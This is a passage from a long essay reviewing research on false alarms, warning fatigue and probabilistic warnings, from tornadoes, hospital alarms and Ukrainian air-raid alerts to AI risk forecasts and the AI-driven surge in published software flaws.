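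A yes-or-no alarm would impose one threshold on all its users. Ugarov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* that most real warning systems, from medical tests to weather alerts, work this way, even though the best threshold depends on the user. Colour codes also lose information. In *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, Taylor (2023) showed 550 UK residents weather warnings in which amber could mean either likely weather of moderate severity or unlikely weather of high severity.

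A stated 5% is also hard to refute. Say a source is equally likely to be good or poor, and events it gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time if it is good and 1% of the time if it is poor. After five non-events in a row, the chance that the source is good falls only from 50% to about 45%, compared with 9% in the earlier example of plain alarms. If the event then happened on the sixth occasion, the chance would rise to about 80%.

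The argument about individual thresholds works only for precautions that people can take separately. The clinic and the shop can make different decisions about their own computers, but a government can't both delay a model's release and allow it. Officials need a single threshold for that decision, and they can't get it from a probability.

### The boy who cried "5% chance of wolf"

In a modern version of Aesop's fable, the boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he hears rustling and shouts the same thing, and only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats the villagers. The boy's figure may have been right, since a 5% daily risk gives a 90% chance of two days in a row without a wolf.

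People tell this parable to defend those who warn of unlikely catastrophes. But it also counts against relying on probabilities, because stating one didn't help the boy. In May 2026, the New Zealand magazine The Spinoff published a similar complaint about weather warnings, that people treat a probability as a prediction and judge it wrong when the worst doesn't happen.

Whether the villagers were foolish depends on what they stood to lose. In Roulston and Smith's version, the wolf threatened only sheep and the threshold for responding was 10%, so staying in bed at a probability of 5% would have been sensible. Here the villagers' own lives were at stake, so 5% was far above any reasonable threshold.

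### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether people make better decisions when given probabilities. They analysed the decisions of 354 students, each playing the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 winter nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't buy salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty, so the cost-loss ratio was 20%. Students who did well could earn a little real money.

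Everyone outside a control group also got advice from a computerised aid. It recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Some students at each threshold also saw the chance of freezing. LeClerc's 2014 doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the full results.

| Aid's threshold | Alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Expected cost per night, advice alone | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
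|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

The cry-wolf effect was modest. With a false alarm ratio of 68% instead of 64%, students' trust in the forecasts was 0.3 points lower on a six-point scale, and their decisions cost about $37 more a night. Their decisions matched the advice 16% more often than the control group's did when the ratio was 64%, but only 5% more often when it was 68%. Insurance Journal quotes the researchers as calling false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

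Reducing the false alarm ratio from 64% to 60% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. With the aid at its best threshold of 20%, adding probabilities saved $59 a night, compared with a statistically insignificant $16 from reducing false alarms. The probabilities closed nearly half of the gap between actual costs and the $920 a night that perfect decisions would have cost. They also increased compliance, but their effect on trust fell just short of significance.

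The experiment compared giving people a lot of new information with slightly reducing false alarms. The false alarm ratio never fell below 53%, so the experiment didn't test how people would treat a system that was usually right. Changing the threshold also changed the number of alarms and misses, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of false alarms. Students whose aid missed 11 of the 18 freezes trusted the forecasts at least as much as the other groups did, so an audience's trust is not good evidence that an institute has set the right threshold.

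### Getting people to leave their default

Plain recommendations do have an advantage. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), eight groups of 30 students played a game for 100 rounds. In each round, a player could risk losing 100 tokens or pay to avoid the risk, which cost 25 tokens in half of the groups and 75 in the rest. Everyone knew that the probability of the loss would average 50%, so without further information the better choice, and the player's default, was to pay 25 but not 75. Some groups also learned the probability for each round, some got a recommendation to pay or take the risk, some got both, and some got neither.

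The table shows how often players made the better choice, with the groups that faced a cost of 25 first.

| Information | When the default was right | When leaving the default was right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% and 77% | 28% and 22% |
| Probability | 78% and 81% | 94% and 88% |
| Recommendation | 87% and 86% | 68% and 62% |
| Both | 83% and 83% | 91% and 82% |

Recommendations worked better for keeping people in their default, and probabilities worked much better for getting them to leave it. Providing both gave most of each benefit.

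Bolton and Katok trace much of the difference to the cry-wolf effect. Their estimates imply that each wrong forecast, whether a false alarm or a false reassurance, lowered the odds that players would later leave their default when they should. The odds fell by about 9% for players who saw only recommendations and about 5% for those who saw probabilities. In a second experiment, with 118 people, explaining how the recommendation was calculated did not significantly improve their choices. This suggests that an institute can't make up for keeping its probabilities private by describing its method.

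In the experiment, when leaving the default meant taking a precaution, that was the better choice only if the loss was more than 75% likely. Nobody had to decide whether a low probability was a good enough reason to abandon a default of doing nothing. This limits the experiment's apparent support for stating probabilities about dangers from AI, where most people's default is to carry on as usual.

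### When a low number reassures

LeClerc's dissertation includes an experiment on that problem. This time 286 students salted roads, and on one night there was a chance of extreme cold, at or below 0°F. They could pay $2,000 for a special treatment or risk a $12,000 penalty, so the treatment was worthwhile if the chance was about 17% or more. The chance varied between students, from 10% to 31%.

Only 19% of the students who saw the probability bought the treatment, compared with 55% of those who saw just a temperature forecast. Even when the chance was 31%, almost twice the threshold, only 29% of the probability group bought it. A third group was told how many times higher the odds were than on a typical winter night, and 70% of them bought the treatment. But 41% of that group also bought it when the chance was 10%, too low for the treatment to be worth buying. This kind of comparison also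 requires a baseline. LeClerc had about a century of temperature records, but an AI institute has no record of typical years for catastrophes and could at most compare a model with its predecessor.

*The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) tested whether adding probabilities to a map of the warning area improved people's decisions about sheltering. When the area included every place with at least a 10% chance of a tornado, people shown probabilities made more correct decisions where the chance was high but fewer where it was low, with no overall gain. When the threshold was about 30%, the probabilities improved decisions overall. *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, a 2025 thesis, reports that probabilistic warnings made the threat seem greater in the places most at risk and smaller farther away, but it did not measure whether people took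 shelter.

This is the most serious objection to giving only a probability in warnings about AI, because many of the feared disasters are unlikely but enormous. Listeners may take "5%" as a reason to do nothing. One remedy is to recommend an action along with the probability. In another of LeClerc's road-salting experiments, advice alone helped only by prompting precautions at low probabilities, and people made their best decisions when they had both the advice and the probability.

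### Changing the number

Someone who has stated a probability can revise it as evidence arrives. Weather forecasters are sometimes reluctant to do this because they fear that inconsistent forecasts will damage trust. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, asked 398 students to advise schools on closing for snow. In each of 130 cases, the students saw one forecast two days ahead and another the day before. Half the students also saw the probability of at least six inches of snow, the level at which schools should close.

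Each inch of error in the second forecast raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, each inch of difference between the two forecasts reduced those odds by about 8%. Students closed schools more often after a revision, which they seemed to treat as a sign of uncertainty. Probabilities improved their decisions and reduced the harm from errors, but average trust rose only from 3.82 to 3.99 on a six-point scale.

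Revisions may not usually increase trust. Most revisions in the experiment were upward, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than the second forecast predicted. In the researchers' earlier, more tightly controlled experiments with successive forecasts, inconsistency reduced trust, though less than inaccuracy did. An AI company that changes its estimate after new tests therefore probably risks less than one that keeps an outdated figure to look consistent.

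### What calibration requires

In one of those earlier experiments, probabilities brought no benefit because the event happened half of the time whatever probability the students had seen. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, events given a 30% chance about 30% of the time, and so on.

To check calibration, a listener needs clearly defined events, outcomes that are known soon, and many forecasts. Events that the good source gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, while those the poor source gives a 5% chance happen 1% of the time. In 100 such forecasts, the chance that at least three of the events happen is 88% for the good source and 8% for the poor one, so a listener could usually tell the two apart. A listener would learn little from ten forecasts, because there is a 60% chance that none of the events happen, even for the good source.

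A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Finley could have announced a 1.8% chance of a tornado every time and been almost perfectly calibrated, but nobody would have known when to take shelter. Useful probabilities must also be higher when an event follows than when none does, which again requires a sensitive detector.

People who want to avoid false precision in a warning often use words instead of numbers. Research reviewed by Bolton and Katok shows that people interpret such words very differently, and that context affects their interpretations. OpenAI's "We cannot rule it out" would have been true whether the chance was 1% or 60%. "Unlikely" and "a small chance" may describe the same probability, but "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening. Juanchich and colleagues object to such negative terms in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate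 science* (2025). Putting a numerical range next to the words makes people's interpretations more consistent.

Ranges may also help when nobody can check the forecast for decades. LeClerc showed 806 people a projection that the world would be 3°F warmer by 2050. Those who also saw a 90% range of 2°F to 4°F gave it an average trust rating of 3.66 out of 6, compared with 3.47 for those who saw only the single figure. But they were no more concerned about the warming.

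### Estimates that nobody can score in time

The road-salting students saw reliable probabilities and learned the outcome after every decision. Neither is possible for forecasts of human extinction from AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 experts and superforecasters. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were especially pessimistic about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

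Their records so far don't settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Todd's comparison, which covered only AI, found the AI experts more accurate about what AI could do, but not about the harm it would cause. A separate project brought together people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and sceptics who put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring their views closer, and one of the best they found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

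Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such figures present speculation as measurement. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stated probabilities partly because they let people track who is usually accurate. This is a good defence of forecasts about the next few years, but it does little to justify Hubinger's 10%, which nobody can score until it is too late to use the result.

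A better defence is that officials can't avoid judging how likely a disaster is. A government that rejects a precaution because it would cost 1% of the possible loss is acting as if the chance were below 1%, and stating a figure at least lets others challenge it. People who disagree about the probability can also reach the same decision. If the tournament's two medians, 1% and 6%, were estimates of a single danger, both would justify a precaution with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5% and rule out one with a ratio of 10%. They would lead to different decisions only for ratios between 1% and 6%.

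AI companies could build a forecasting record on nearer events. Before testing a model, a company could publish the probability that the model will reach the critical level for hacking. If five companies each did this for five models a year in each of four areas of risk, they would produce 100 forecasts a year with known outcomes. Those forecasts would provide less evidence than 100 independent ones, because forecasts about similar models would tend to be wrong together. A good record on hacking tests wouldn't prove that a company could estimate the chance of extinction, but listeners would learn whether events it calls 5% likely happen about 5% of the time.

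## Do people stop responding after false alarms? Evidence from storms, fires and war

The modern idea of a cry-wolf effect comes from the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose 1984 book *Cry Wolf* reported laboratory experiments on fear. Breznitz told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. Their physical reactions, such as changes in heart rate, were weaker the second time. In *Crying Wolf*, a review of research on warning fatigue, Mackie (2011) quotes Breznitz's claim that a later episode is "automatically altered by past experience".

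These experiments measured fear, but someone who is less afraid of a storm may still go down to the basement. Later researchers have measured trust, intentions, behaviour and deaths, and some of their disagreements arise because they measured different things.

### Tornado warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, after allowing for differences such as storm strength. A one-standard-deviation rise in the local ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries.

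However, Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone took shelter. Tornadoes are hard to see in hilly or wooded country, so forecasters there might confirm fewer of their warnings and residents might notice the danger later. Such places could have more false alarms and more deaths even if residents trusted warnings as much as people elsewhere.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 storms or warnings, usually within a month, and asked what they had done. Their estimates imply that when a county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link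 between false alarms and protective behaviour, but urged caution. Only 11% of the households they tried took part, and the simple correlations were weak.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who thought the National Weather Service made more errors trusted it less, and that people with less trust said they would be less likely to respond to a future warning. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust, so forecasters who raise their warning threshold to protect their credibility may lose some of it by missing more tornadoes.

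Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no sign that false alarms make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. They surveyed about 4,000 residents of 12 southeastern states in 2016. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action, which is evidence against both the cry-wolf effect and warning fatigue. But the average county ratio was about 87%, and some 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. Nearly all the counties had ratios above 70%, so the survey would not detect a loss of willingness to respond that mostly occurs as the ratio rises from 40% to 70%.

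### A ratio that residents do not notice

Residents have little idea of the local false alarm ratio. About 65% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of their counties more than half of the warnings had been false. The actual ratio did not predict these ratings once the researchers allowed for other factors, and Lim and colleagues also found no correlation between the actual and perceived ratios. The weather service does not announce that a warning was false or explain why, so people judge from what they see and hear. People who trusted their local forecasters more thought there were fewer false alarms.

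The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. Both teams asked how frequent false alarms were. If a county gets one warning a year and it is always false, its false alarm ratio is 100%, yet a resident can correctly say that false alarms are rare.

It is harder to explain how a ratio that people do not notice could change their behaviour. People may copy their neighbours. If most households on a street have given up sheltering after years of false alarms, a newcomer may stay upstairs too without ever counting warnings. Or the ratio may be a marker for some other feature of the county. The interviews do not show which explanation is right.

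People's perceptions of false alarms also don't reliably predict their behaviour. In the southeastern surveys, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take protective action. Someone who follows the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take more precautions, which would produce this result even if false alarms discourage people from acting. But Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

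Forecasters began trying to reduce false alarms before researchers agreed on their effects. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that they did so after 2011, even at the risk of missing storms or warning people later. Simmons and Sutter had found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size on casualties. This gave forecasters reason to take false alarms seriously, but it also suggested that the weather service could not save lives by reducing false alarms at the expense of warning time, or the reverse.

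### Close calls

In June 2026, Wellington, New Zealand, declared a local emergency and ordered evacuations because forecasters expected powerful swells to flood the coast. Hundreds of people left, but there was little damage. Victoria University of Wellington reports that the media then asked whether the warning had been an overreaction that would cause warning fatigue. A warning like this doesn't fit well into the usual table of hits and false alarms, because the forecasters had a real reason for concern but the worst did not happen.

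Official tornado statistics have the same problem. The weather service counts a warning as false if no tornado occurs, if nobody can confirm one, or if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or period. In *False alarms and close calls* (2007), Barnes and colleagues argue for replacing the two categories with a spectrum of accuracy, where close calls fall between hits and complete false alarms.

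Many residents make a similar distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and some of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction. Someone who watches a funnel cloud pass two miles away may decide the warning was right, but a near miss can also persuade people they were never at risk.

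It is unclear whether calling these events close calls would make people more willing to respond, because how people defined a false alarm did not predict whether they took protective action. Forecasters would also be tempted to call every false alarm a close call. They could avoid this by defining a close call beforehand, for example as a tornado within five miles of the warned area. Google could similarly state how close to a critical capability level a model must come for an alert to count as justified.

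### Hurricanes and bushfires

In the summer of 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran both threatened South Carolina but came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked coastal residents about their decisions to evacuate, and reported in 1998 that an unnecessary evacuation for Bertha had little influence on those decisions for Fran. Trainor and colleagues cite this among several studies of disasters that found no significant cry-wolf effect. People can follow a hurricane on television for days and see it turn away, so they know why the warning did not come true. But this is a weak test because it covers only one earlier false alarm, and people might respond differently after ten.

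Bushfire warnings in Australia are more open-ended, because officials usually issue them when the weather and vegetation are dangerous, before any fire has started. Mackie pointed out in 2011 that researchers who called warning fatigue a myth often also described people becoming complacent after repeated warnings. One of them had written only that false alarms do not always weaken later warnings, which implies that they sometimes do.

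The Bushfire CRC's official summary of Mackie's later doctoral research is titled *Warning fatigue is not a myth*. In her thesis, Mackie argues that earlier researchers had mostly studied disasters that arrive soon after the warning, and that people may react differently to a threat that lasts for months or years.

The distinction is plausible, but Mackie's measurements give it little support. She had 33 people fill in a monthly questionnaire about their trust in warnings, their scepticism and their sense of being over-warned. Their average fatigue score fell by only about 7% over the season. She suggests that winter media reports about the coming season had already tired people out. However, she had no scores from before the season, and that summer was so wet that people worried more about floods than fires. Because the questionnaire measured only attitudes, it cannot show whether anyone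 ignored a warning.

Some of the people she interviewed seem to have been rejecting the advice more than tiring of the warnings. The fire service had told one resident to rake up fallen leaves, but the resident replied that they were all back the next day because the house was in a forest. Another had planned to go to the nearest official refuge but found it was a construction site.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

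Wars provide better data on repeated warnings, because the same people may hear hundreds of them. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. They used location data from 17 million mobile devices, covering about 60% of Ukraine's connected population, to compare people's movements in the minutes before and after each alert.

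People's movement was steady before an alert and rose sharply right after it, as they hurried to shelter. The response was strongest in the first four months and much weaker from July to September.

People may have moved less because they had found shelter nearby. Many Ukrainians followed the "rule of two walls", staying indoors with at least two walls between themselves and the street. The researchers therefore looked at people who were at least 100 metres from home throughout the alert, and found almost the same decline in movement. They also checked the phones' altitude readings, which fell after alerts early in the war as people went underground, but hardly changed after alerts by the summer.

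False alarms do not seem to have caused the decline, because the response fell by about as much in places where recent alerts had more often come before a real attack as it did elsewhere. It fell further in places that had spent more time under alert during the previous three weeks. This evidence points to warning fatigue rather than a cry-wolf effect. However, the comparison of false alarms only split places at the median, and people may judge alerts partly by news from the rest of the country.

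Some of the decline could be a reasonable response to the accumulated burden of sheltering rather than fatigue. Each trip to a shelter takes time from sleep or work, and people cannot keep that up through a war with no known end. They are in a similar position to the animal in the model by Trimmer and colleagues, which would starve if it fled from every hint of a predator.

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people's responses to the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35–45% of the number recorded. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they might have avoided a further 8–15% of the recorded casualties. These estimates rely on a relationship between movement and casualties that the researchers measured early in the war. If they are roughly right, the alerts prevented many more casualties than fatigue led to, so sending frequent alerts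 was far better than sending none.

### Wildfire alerts in Chile

In February 2024, wildfires around Valparaíso in Chile killed 137 people. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) used records from about 580,000 phones to count how many were connected to each mobile tower. In some warned areas, that number fell by over 80% within an hour and a half of the first evacuation alert. The next day's first alert had no visible effect on the overall pattern, although wealthier areas reacted somewhat to that day's messages.

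Elejalde and colleagues suggest alert fatigue as an explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than in Ukraine. Communities that got their first alert on the second day also reacted less, even though they had received no earlier alerts themselves. By then, people had also had a night to learn where the fire was and decide whether they were in danger.

Many people left without being told to. The researchers' index implies that the number of connected phones fell by about 64% in poorer areas without a warning and about 93% in those with one. In wealthy areas, the figures were about 90% and 96%. The alert therefore seems to have made the most difference to poorer people, while wealthier people largely left anyway. However, 90% is surprisingly high for places without a warning, and a network failure would look the same as an evacuation in these data.

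### How large the effect is

Field evidence supports a cry-wolf effect somewhere between zero and moderate. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a recent study of the effect at Osnabrück University, says a lot of research "hints" that people become more reluctant to respond after too many false alarms. The same article describes Carnation, an American town where a dam siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said that if it sounded again, she would probably panic but wait to find out whether it was real. Surveys that record only whether people responded would miss this kind of delay, which can be fatal if a dam has failed.

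The tornado studies also provide a check on Roulston and Smith's simplest compliance curve, in which compliance falls by two percentage points for each one-point rise in the false alarm ratio. If half of residents respond to warnings, the estimate from Trainor and colleagues implies a fall of only about half a point for the same rise. The results from Lim and colleagues suggest no fall.

Even half a point can matter when a missed disaster is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose a county gets 20 tornado warnings every three years, 15 of them are false, and half of residents respond. One more false alarm would raise the share of false warnings from 75% to about 76% and lower compliance by about 0.6 percentage points. If being caught unprepared is 100 times as bad as sheltering unnecessarily, the lost responses to the next five real tornadoes would do about six times as much harm as the false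 alarm itself.

A forecaster who accounts for this, and for the compliance gained from each correct warning, should raise the threshold for warning from a 1% chance of a tornado to about 6%. This assumes that false alarms caused the difference between counties and that their effect lasts three years. If false alarms have no effect, the threshold should stay at 1%. Both figures are far below the threshold of about 58% that Roulston and Smith's simplest curve gave for cheap precautions. The evidence is therefore a reason to withhold warnings when the danger is very unlikely, but not to wait until it is nearly certain.

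### What keeps people responding

Preparation may matter more than accurate warnings. In the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, people whose households had an emergency plan had about 2.2 times the odds of taking protective action. By the same estimates, the weather service would have to cut the false alarm ratio by 38 percentage points to have the same effect. Cautious families are more likely to make plans, so persuading other families to make one would probably raise their odds by less. But a plan also makes it easier to respond, because people already know where to go.

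Specific, credible information also seems to help. Around national holidays such as Independence Day, Ukraine's government published intelligence about planned Russian attacks in addition to the usual alerts. Van Dijcke and colleagues found that people responded about 50% more strongly to alerts on those days than to similar alerts in the same period, though the danger may also have seemed greater then for other reasons. People 275 kilometres from the front line responded about half as strongly as people beside it, even within a single alert region, which suggests that warnings work better when the danger feels close.

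The evidence on trust is less consistent. Ripberger and colleagues linked trust to what people said they would do, but in the interviews after real storms, it did not predict what people had done. None of these studies directly tested whether explaining a false alarm restores the response to the next one. An explanation could at least correct the belief, common among the people interviewed, that forecasters had no good reason to warn. How disruptive a precaution is probably also matters, since Ukrainians had to interrupt their lives for every alert, whereas a household can easily go down to the basement for a few tornado warnings a year.

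Like bushfire warnings, warnings about AI concern a danger that may last for years, that most people cannot see for themselves, and that nobody can declare over. If Mackie is right about long-lasting dangers, these conditions encourage fatigue. AI warnings also tend to lack the local, practical advice that the Australians wanted. But most AI warnings require no action from the public, so they do not impose the repeated burden that Ukrainians faced. The people most likely to tire are those who have to act on every alert, such as the OpenAI teams that respond to security flags.

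## Repeated alerts to computer users, clinicians and operators

Nurses, security analysts and web users may get many alerts in a day, so researchers can measure their responses more directly than people's responses to tornado warnings. The results suggest that people often use "alert fatigue" to describe three separate problems.

Habituation is a fall in the brain's response to a repeated stimulus, and it can happen even if every alert is true. Rational discounting means matching one's response to the share of past alarms that were true. Overload means having more alerts than one has time to check, however much one trusts them. Discounting produces a cry-wolf effect, while habituation and overload produce warning fatigue.

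| Mechanism | What makes it worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Seeing the same alert again and again | A changed appearance, or a break from the alert |
| Rational discounting | A high false alarm ratio | A more sensitive detector, or a higher threshold |
| Overload | More alerts than people can check | Fewer alerts, better sorting or more staff |

Discounting alarms is not always rational. Suppose one alarm in five is true and a miss is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary check. An operator who answers only one alarm in five, to match that share, will miss about 80% of the real dangers, so checking every alarm would be far better.

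People also misjudge how good an alarm is. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students picked out faulty products with the help of an automated adviser. The adviser was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% for the rest. Without it, students were expected to be right about 80% of the time. Students with the better adviser relied on it too little, but did better when told after each decision whether they had been right. Those with the worse adviser relied on it too much, even with this feedback.

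### Browser warnings

In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million security warnings that people saw during ordinary use of Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, they clicked through a third of Firefox's and 70% of Chrome's.

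Most people therefore heeded most kinds of warning. They may have heeded connection warnings less because they discounted them, since a badly configured website can trigger one without any attack. The gap between the browsers suggests that design matters too, although their users may also have differed. Firefox remembered by default that a user had chosen to trust a site, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings.

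Felt and other researchers at Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning to make the safe choice more prominent. In a field experiment reported in 2015, the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The researchers also wanted people to understand the warning, but concluded that they had failed at that.

In a 2015 study of habituation, researchers at Brigham Young University scanned volunteers' brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time volunteers saw a warning and continued to fall after that. It fell less when the warning's appearance changed. In a later experiment over a five-day working week, attention partly recovered overnight.

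A weaker brain response doesn't prove that someone will ignore a warning, because a familiar image may take less effort to recognise. The same team therefore ran a three-week field experiment with people who saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their phones. Compliance fell substantially with the standard warning and much less with one that kept changing its appearance. This is good evidence that habituation affects behaviour, but changing a warning's appearance doesn't reduce false alarms, and if almost every alert is false, the extra attention goes mostly to false alarms.

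### Hospital alarms

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a reading such as heart rate passes a set limit. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced over 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients, and about 187 alarms per bed per day were audible. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

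An alarm can also be accurate and still need no action, for example when a patient's heart rate rises briefly and settles by itself. A 2015 study by Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used video to follow 36 nurses at a children's hospital. About 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when more of these alarms had sounded in the previous two hours. They may have been discounting the alarms, but nurses with many alarms may also be busier, which could partly explain the slower responses.

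Wiczorek and Meyer explain that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to minimise missed events. Boston Medical Center did the opposite on a ward for heart patients. Staff widened the heart-rate limits and silenced some minor alarms, and the number of audible alarms fell by 89%. They reported in 2014 that no patient had been harmed by a missed event. The study compared one ward before and after the change, so it could not rule out a small rise in rare, serious misses. But it does show that a ward can remove most of its audible alarms without an obvious loss of safety, presumably because so few of them had needed action.

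### Air traffic controllers and drivers

Frequent false alarms do not always slow people down. Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system* (Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records for 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. At facilities where a larger share of alerts were false, controllers were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond late, and aircraft were no more likely to come too close together.

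Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. They are experts who watch the same aircraft on radar, so the alert is a second check on their judgement. Someone who relies entirely on the alarm might respond differently. The comparison also covered only five facilities, and it provides little evidence about how controllers would treat alarms that were false 90% of the time, as many hospital alarms are.

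Drivers can also see the danger for themselves, but in recent experiments false alarms made warnings useless to them. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 46 drivers short dashcam videos, each containing a hazard, and asked them to locate it as quickly as possible. A warning tone half a second beforehand sped up responses by about 400 milliseconds, even though the system gave no tone for one hazard in five.

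In a second experiment, with 48 other drivers, only half of the videos contained a hazard. The tones were right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the tones than without them. Ignoring the 50% tone was reasonable, because a hazard was no more likely after a tone than without one. The 80% tone was informative, but drivers seem to have ignored it too.

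The drivers located over 90% of the hazards, which left little room for a tone to help. The change in hazard frequency may also have affected the result. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers benefited from imperfect warnings. Song and Wolfe note that several of those studies had eight or fewer false alarms in a session, while theirs had at least 20. They suggest that drivers may stop listening after a certain number of false alarms, whatever the ratio. Drivers are also more forgiving of an "unnecessary" alarm, one with a visible reason, much as some residents accept a warning about a tornado that nearly hit them.

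### The surge in software flaws

AI is now multiplying the alerts security teams receive. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 newly published software flaws in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code for flaws.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published security flaws. The rest are still real flaws that someone might exploit later, so alerts about them are not strictly false alarms. They are more like accurate hospital alarms that need no immediate action. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) advises security teams to consider known attacks, their own exposure and the possible damage to their business, as well as severity scores, when deciding what to fix first.

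It is unclear whether the typical new flaw is less dangerous than before. VulnCheck finds that the exploited share has stayed stable, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled. Martin Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, describes an analysis by Cisco's security researchers in which published flaws rose by 105% in a year, but additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws by only 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks such attacks, cautions against dividing one count by the other, since published flaws have increased partly because more organisations can now register them.

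Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its models to find flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the project had produced 37,966 findings by early November. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. VulnCheck (2026), in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, calculates that Anthropic had added 11,813 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

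The ledger probably understates the fixes. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. But Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the staff to check its findings. By October 8 it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

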